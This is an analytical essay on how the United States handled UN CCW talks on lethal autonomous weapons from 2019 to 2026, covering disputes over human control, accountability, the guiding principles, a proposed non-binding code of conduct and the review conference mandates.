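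American and Russian opposition to the term is well supported, but the claims about France and Britain in August depend largely on Acheson. Reaching Critical Will's speaker lists show that the United States, France and Russia spoke on the draft report's conclusions on 21 August, but not what they said. The United Kingdom appears only earlier that day. ICT4Peace tentatively included Britain, but not France, among the states that dismissed the term in March. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, by contrast, name Britain among the states that offered alternative wording as a compromise.

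Acheson says that the phrase "human control" disappeared from the draft early, before the final night. Stop Killer Robots was already complaining on 20 August, in its *Statement to CCW GGE meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems, 20-21 August* (2019), that the text downplayed human control.

Human control remained part of the debate despite the US objection. The final report still referred to "elements of control and judgement", and in September 2020 Human Rights Watch (2020) estimated that at least three-quarters of states focused on human control. By 2025 the GGE was discussing "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Human Rights Watch (2025), which combines the American term, "judgement", with "control", the term it was meant to replace.

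### Who is responsible when a weapon hits the wrong vehicle?

Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon to spend two hours searching a stretch of road for armored vehicles. The weapon mistakes a truck carrying farm machinery for a tank and kills the driver.

Under the American rules, the commander is responsible for the decision to use the weapon there. If the commander knew that civilian trucks used the road and that the weapon often mistook them for tanks, the attack may well have violated the rules on proportionality or precautions. If the commander had intelligence that the road was closed to civilians, and the weapon had performed well in realistic tests, the commander probably broke no rule.

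The operator could be at fault for ignoring the training or altering the weapon without permission. The officials who approved the weapon and the people who designed it are responsible for any of their decisions that IHL governs, but the United States does not specify which design decisions those are. A careless programming choice made years before the war might not violate IHL. The state is responsible for any violation of the law that these people commit on its behalf.

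It also matters whether the mistake was a malfunction. A broken sensor clearly would be one. But the sensor may have worked normally while the software mistook a truck for a tank, as it had in one test out of a hundred. The conclusion about malfunctions does not settle this case. Under the American reading of proportionality, the commander should have included that error rate in the expected harm to civilians. The attack could still have been lawful if the expected harm was not excessive and the commander took feasible precautions.

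It may be that nobody violated IHL, and outsiders would find this hard to check. Ney argued that civilian deaths alone do not show that a military like that of the United States broke the law. An investigator would need to know what the attackers intended, what military advantage the commander expected and how much care they took. Reports by outside groups rarely contain this information. For an autonomous weapon, investigators would probably also need its test results and software records. Ney also rejected the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over American personnel, so in practice the United States would conduct most of the inquiry itself.

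### The accountability gap and the case for control

Some governments feared an accountability gap, in which no one could properly be held to account for something terrible a weapon did. Brazil warned that LAWS could dilute the concept of accountability, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report. Mexico believed that fully autonomous systems could not, by definition, meet the accountability standards of the Geneva Conventions, according to Seminar's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*. The United States denied that there was a gap, arguing that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose. Wall made the analogy that someone who kills with a knife or gun is just as responsible as someone who kills with bare hands.

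The United States is right that there will usually be someone to question, since people approve and launch these weapons. But under its own rules a civilian death can be nobody's fault, as it can under IHL when an artillery shell misfires. The stronger objection is that autonomy could make such deaths more common, or divide the decisions among so many people that no one's part amounts to a violation. Wall's comparison to a knife does little to answer this objection, because a knife does not select its victim. How serious the problem is depends on how well armies can test the weapons and predict what they will do.

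The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) treats human control as necessary for legal and ethical reasons. Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, developed the legal argument in their contribution to the Rio seminar. They argued that commanders need to control a weapon, and to understand it and its surroundings, to make meaningful legal judgments. A commander who does not know where, when or against what a weapon will use force has less to base a judgment on. If they are right, judgment depends on control more than the United States acknowledged.

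The United States answered that people can set limits in advance. For example, they can confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, or program it to attack only sources of radar signals that civilian equipment does not normally emit. iPRAW, an international panel of scientists, agreed that such limits may help operators reduce problems, but said that the limits do not make the system itself more predictable. In the truck example, a boundary would keep the weapon over the road but would not stop it from mistaking the truck for a tank. iPRAW also considered national weapons reviews insufficient without further regulation.

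Austria, Brazil and Mexico argued on ethical grounds that a person should be directly involved in decisions to use force. The United States answered in its 2018 working paper that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than not using it. Evidence of fewer civilian casualties could support that argument, but it would not satisfy a government that objects to a machine selecting people to kill, however accurately.

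## Did the United States treat the principles as a sufficient outcome?

The United States took two of the three positions that together would amount to treating the principles as sufficient. It argued throughout that no treaty was needed, and by September 2020 it was also calling the principles the right basis for policy. The third position is that the GGE had nothing left to do, and the United States did not say this. In 2020 it sent the group eleven pages of comments and proposals, and in 2021 it called for a code of conduct, an idea it had rejected three years earlier.

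### The dispute over "frameworks" in August 2019

Gjorgjinski's draft report for the August 2019 session gave the GGE two more years of talks on "the clarification and development of normative and operational frameworks". Acheson described the phrase as deliberately vague. Supporters of a ban could take it to mean a treaty, and other governments political guidelines or something weaker. Acheson reports that the American delegation objected because it was convinced the phrase could only mean a treaty.

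If that is right, the United States opposed a treaty but not further talks. But the evidence is thin. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, a summary Reaching Critical Will wrote after the session, blames both countries for objecting to references to human control but names only Russia as objecting to the framework. Both accounts come from the same organization, and neither quotes the American delegation.

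Both could still be accurate, because the wording changed during the session. The later draft referred to the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework", with "and development" in brackets. *Convergence* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organization PAX, explains that the brackets marked words governments had not yet agreed on. The later draft also referred to "the" framework, as if one already existed. That may have made the draft easier to accept for a government that regarded existing IHL as the framework.

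### The November 2019 mandate

Acheson (2019) reported in *While a few countries control the CCW* that the choice between considering and developing a framework went to the High Contracting Parties. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, says that the vast majority of states that spoke on the issue at the parties' November meeting supported "development". It also says that Russia and the United States opposed any legally binding instrument or political measures on the grounds that existing law was sufficient.

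It is unclear which wording the United States backed. The speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2019) shows that the American delegation spoke on the GGE's report on 14 November and took the floor five times the next day, when the meeting adopted its own final report, but it does not record what the delegation said. Delegates also negotiated the final report behind closed doors without campaigners present, which Acheson complained about in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (2019). A government opposed to political measures would presumably have preferred "consideration", but that is a guess.

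In the end the meeting kept all three words. It told the GGE to use the guiding principles, its own earlier conclusions, and the legal, technological and military aspects of the subject as a basis for recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of the framework. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Alarm bells ring on killer robots* called this goal "convoluted and ambiguous". Brehm observed in *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, a commentary for the group Article 36, that it left room for initiatives in "radically different directions".

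Because the meeting worked by consensus, the United States had to accept "development" along with everyone else. It also accepted a mandate to use the principles as material for later recommendations. This does not prove that it wanted those recommendations, since a government may agree to two more years of talks just because refusing would look bad. The United States' 2020 papers are better evidence of what it wanted.

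### What the 2020 commentary was for

Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, whom the November meeting had approved as the next GGE chair, invited governments to comment on how to put the principles into practice at the national level. The United States responded in its commentaries of 1 September 2020, where it called the principles "a foundation for the GGE's future work" and added that they could also guide states in developing and using the weapons responsibly.

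The paper proposed more work on seven of the eleven principles. For (a) to (d), on the law, responsibility, human-machine interaction and accountability, it offered draft conclusions for the GGE to adopt. For (e), it offered good practices for weapons reviews. For (g), it proposed that the GGE extend the list of risks and precautions in its 2019 report, and for (h), that the GGE catalog ways of using the technology to protect civilians. For the other four, it only explained U.S. views.

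The United States also regarded the principles as a "cohesive framework" in which work on one principle would help with the others. For example, a clearer account of what IHL requires would help lawyers review a new weapon, and the review would give them a chance to consider how people will operate it and what could go wrong.

These were real proposals for further work, but adopting them would have required little change from the United States and more from other governments. Several of the conclusions restate law that the United States already accepted. The practices on human-machine interaction, which it described as its own, come largely from the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

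In its comments on (j) and (k), the United States set limits on where the work could lead. Under principle (j), CCW talks should not hamper "peaceful uses" of autonomous technology. The United States agreed, and mentioned driverless cars and more accurate medical diagnosis. It then argued that governments should not restrict research on the grounds that someone could use the results in weapons, and that they should not hinder "defensive or other beneficial" uses either. Defensive uses include military ones, so the American reading extends a principle about peaceful technology to some weapons.

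Principle (k) calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the issue, but the United States went further and called the GGE "the appropriate multilateral forum". Its reasons were that governments can send technical and military experts, that states with relevant practice take part, and that the group adopts its reports by consensus. If the CCW is the only proper forum, the consensus requirement lets the United States block any new rule it dislikes.

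### "Form must follow function"

The GGE met on 21 September 2020 under a replacement chair. In its opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US delegation reminded the others that their task was to produce consensus recommendations on the normative and operational framework. It then listed six areas from its commentary and said each could contribute to "strengthening the normative and operational framework".

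A year after reportedly objecting to the phrase, the United States was using it freely to mean existing law, together with agreed explanations of that law and good practices for applying it. The November mandate allowed this meaning, but also the very different one used by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which considered a treaty the "optimal normative framework". The treaty would require states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force and would prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without it. It could also limit how long and how widely other weapons that select targets operate.

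A further American statement in September, also headed *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), discussed the options for an outcome. The delegation argued that "form must follow function", meaning that governments should settle the substance before choosing a treaty, a declaration or another format. It had "not been persuaded that a new treaty is necessary", because it considered existing IHL robust and coherent. It also preferred formats that states could keep discussing and refining as the technology changed.

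The US preference for texts that are easy to revise favors non-binding ones, since amending a treaty is slow. Still, the delegation said it was "not persuaded", which is less final than a flat refusal, and it supported more work between sessions.

In the same statement, the United States called the principles the best "immediately available" vehicle for "clarifying and further developing the normative framework." This sentence comes closest to the common claim that the United States considered the principles enough, but it presents them as a way to develop the framework further, and "immediately available" allows for something better later. The delegation then asked the GGE to elaborate the principles, as it had in 2019.

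### Were the principles only a guide for the talks?

Critics gave the principles a much smaller role. In its May 2020 *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that they were "simply intended to guide the deliberations" and were never supposed to be an end in themselves. It did not want them to provide even the structure for an outcome. Human Rights Watch also considered them an inadequate response to increasing autonomy in weapons. Brehm objected that they do not commit anyone to particular behavior, so a company or investor looking for regulatory guidance would learn little from them.

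In its statement on options, the United States rejected the view that the principles were a sufficient outcome. It said they were useful for more than guiding the GGE. It also said that the High Contracting Parties, in endorsing them in November 2019, had intended to begin "a broader process" of giving states meaningful outcomes.

The text supports the United States on one point. Several principles advise states on handling weapons, such as by reviewing them before use and protecting them from hackers, and a government can follow that advice whatever happens in Geneva. Kārkliņš had also asked for comments on national implementation. The American claim about what states intended in November is harder to accept. The mandate they agreed on at that meeting only made the principles a basis for the GGE's recommendations, and they had endorsed the principles for very different reasons.

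The critics are right that the principles are a weak policy measure, since they contain no limit that would stop a government from fielding a weapon it already considered lawful. The two sides agreed that more work was needed but disagreed about whether it should lead to obligations.

### The code of conduct

After the pandemic disrupted its schedule, the GGE met for twenty days between August and December 2021, chaired by Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium. Its mandate was about to expire, and the Sixth Review Conference was due to decide what came next. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), which wanted the conference to open negotiations on a new protocol, the adequacy of existing IHL was a dominant theme of the September discussions.

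The United States submitted written proposals on 11 June. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, cites them for the familiar American argument that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement. France, Japan and Russia took a similar view. The United States also joined Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan in a discussion paper that built on four elements of further work proposed by Chile, which supports a ban.

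Delegations shared some common ground on substance. Most, including those of the United States, Austria and Ireland, wanted to regulate weapons according to how people use them rather than how autonomous they are. Delegations also seemed to be moving toward agreement on prohibiting weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. This would have required little change from the United States, which already considered such weapons unlawful. The American delegation said it was too early for recommendations on the risk of bias in targeting algorithms but accepted the subject as a possible area of future work.

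AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reports that Joshua Dorosin told the GGE on 2 December that the best way forward was "the development of a non-binding code of conduct". He said a code would help states promote responsible behavior and comply with international law. In 2018 he had called negotiating such a code premature, so American policy had clearly changed. The change of administration in January 2021 may have contributed, but the September 2020 statement had already pointed toward a non-binding text. The conclusions and practices proposed in that statement probably indicate what the code would have contained.

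Campaigners were unimpressed. Clare Conboy of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told AFP that states had a historic opportunity to ensure meaningful human control, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that a separate process would be more effective than the CCW. In 2020, the campaign had said that codes of conduct have value but are not enough alone, and that some such measures would be more productive once a treaty was in place. India joined the United States in criticizing a binding agreement.

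The code was one of several non-binding ideas under discussion. The Congressional Research Service (2021) listed it alongside a French and German proposal for a committee of technical experts to advise the CCW. Even Russia, which opposed new norms, said it could support a manual or compendium of existing law. But Bruun reports that the United States "made great efforts" to promote its code, which suggests that it was not satisfied with the principles.

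### The Sixth Review Conference

The better evidence for the common claim comes from the same week. Pecsteen had proposed a political declaration to record the GGE's achievements, followed by a new mandate to work toward an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". India, Turkey and the United States objected that the draft declaration went too far and did not reflect consensus. Bruun reports that they wanted it to be based on earlier agreed texts, including the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that merely repeating the principles would ignore years of progress.

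In this dispute, the United States used the 2019 principles to limit what states could declare in 2021. It could fairly argue that a consensus declaration should contain only points on which states agree, but under the consensus rule it helped decide which points those were.

The word "instrument" revived the problem of August 2019. Some delegations thought it suggested a treaty and wanted a mandate that did not prejudge the outcome. Bruun cites an American statement of 8 December as an example of this concern. The concern was consistent with the American rule that "form must follow function", but the United States also settled the form in advance by asking for a non-binding code, so it applied the rule more strictly to other governments' proposals than to its own.

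Russia was a larger obstacle. It opposed the chair's plan entirely and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged. The GGE ended its December session with a few minimal paragraphs and no recommendation on a mandate. The chair had to issue the substantive sections as a personal summary, which carries less weight.

Informal consultations then rescued the talks. At the Review Conference of 13–17 December, the states gave the GGE ten days in 2022 to examine proposals and work out by consensus "possible measures", again related to the framework. Most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty days, and many had wanted more ambitious terms. Sixteen states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Norway as well as Austria and Brazil, jointly complained, saying that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

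The United States had avoided both a negotiating mandate and the draft declaration, but it had not obtained its code of conduct either.

### From "possible measures" to "an instrument"

In March 2022, the United States and five other countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea) submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It continued the 2020 approach, with more detailed principles and practices but no new treaty. By June, states were expressing skepticism about such non-binding proposals, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Growing Consensus on Policy at UN Discussions on AWS* (2022).

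The American position changed little. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States described the GGE as "the best opportunity to advance international efforts on LAWS" and counted the eleven principles among the group's achievements.

Support for a treaty kept growing. Human Rights Watch reports that a record number of states wanted to negotiate binding rules when the GGE finished another three years of work on 5 September 2026. Stop Killer Robots put the number of supporters at 130 and opponents at about a dozen, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

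When the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, Edwards reported that the United States would probably oppose a move to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference overran into Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed that day to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument has no settled legal status, and Løvold warns that governments could still stall its adoption as a binding protocol. The United States, which worried in 2021 that the word "instrument" implied a treaty, has now accepted the word but has not agreed to a treaty.
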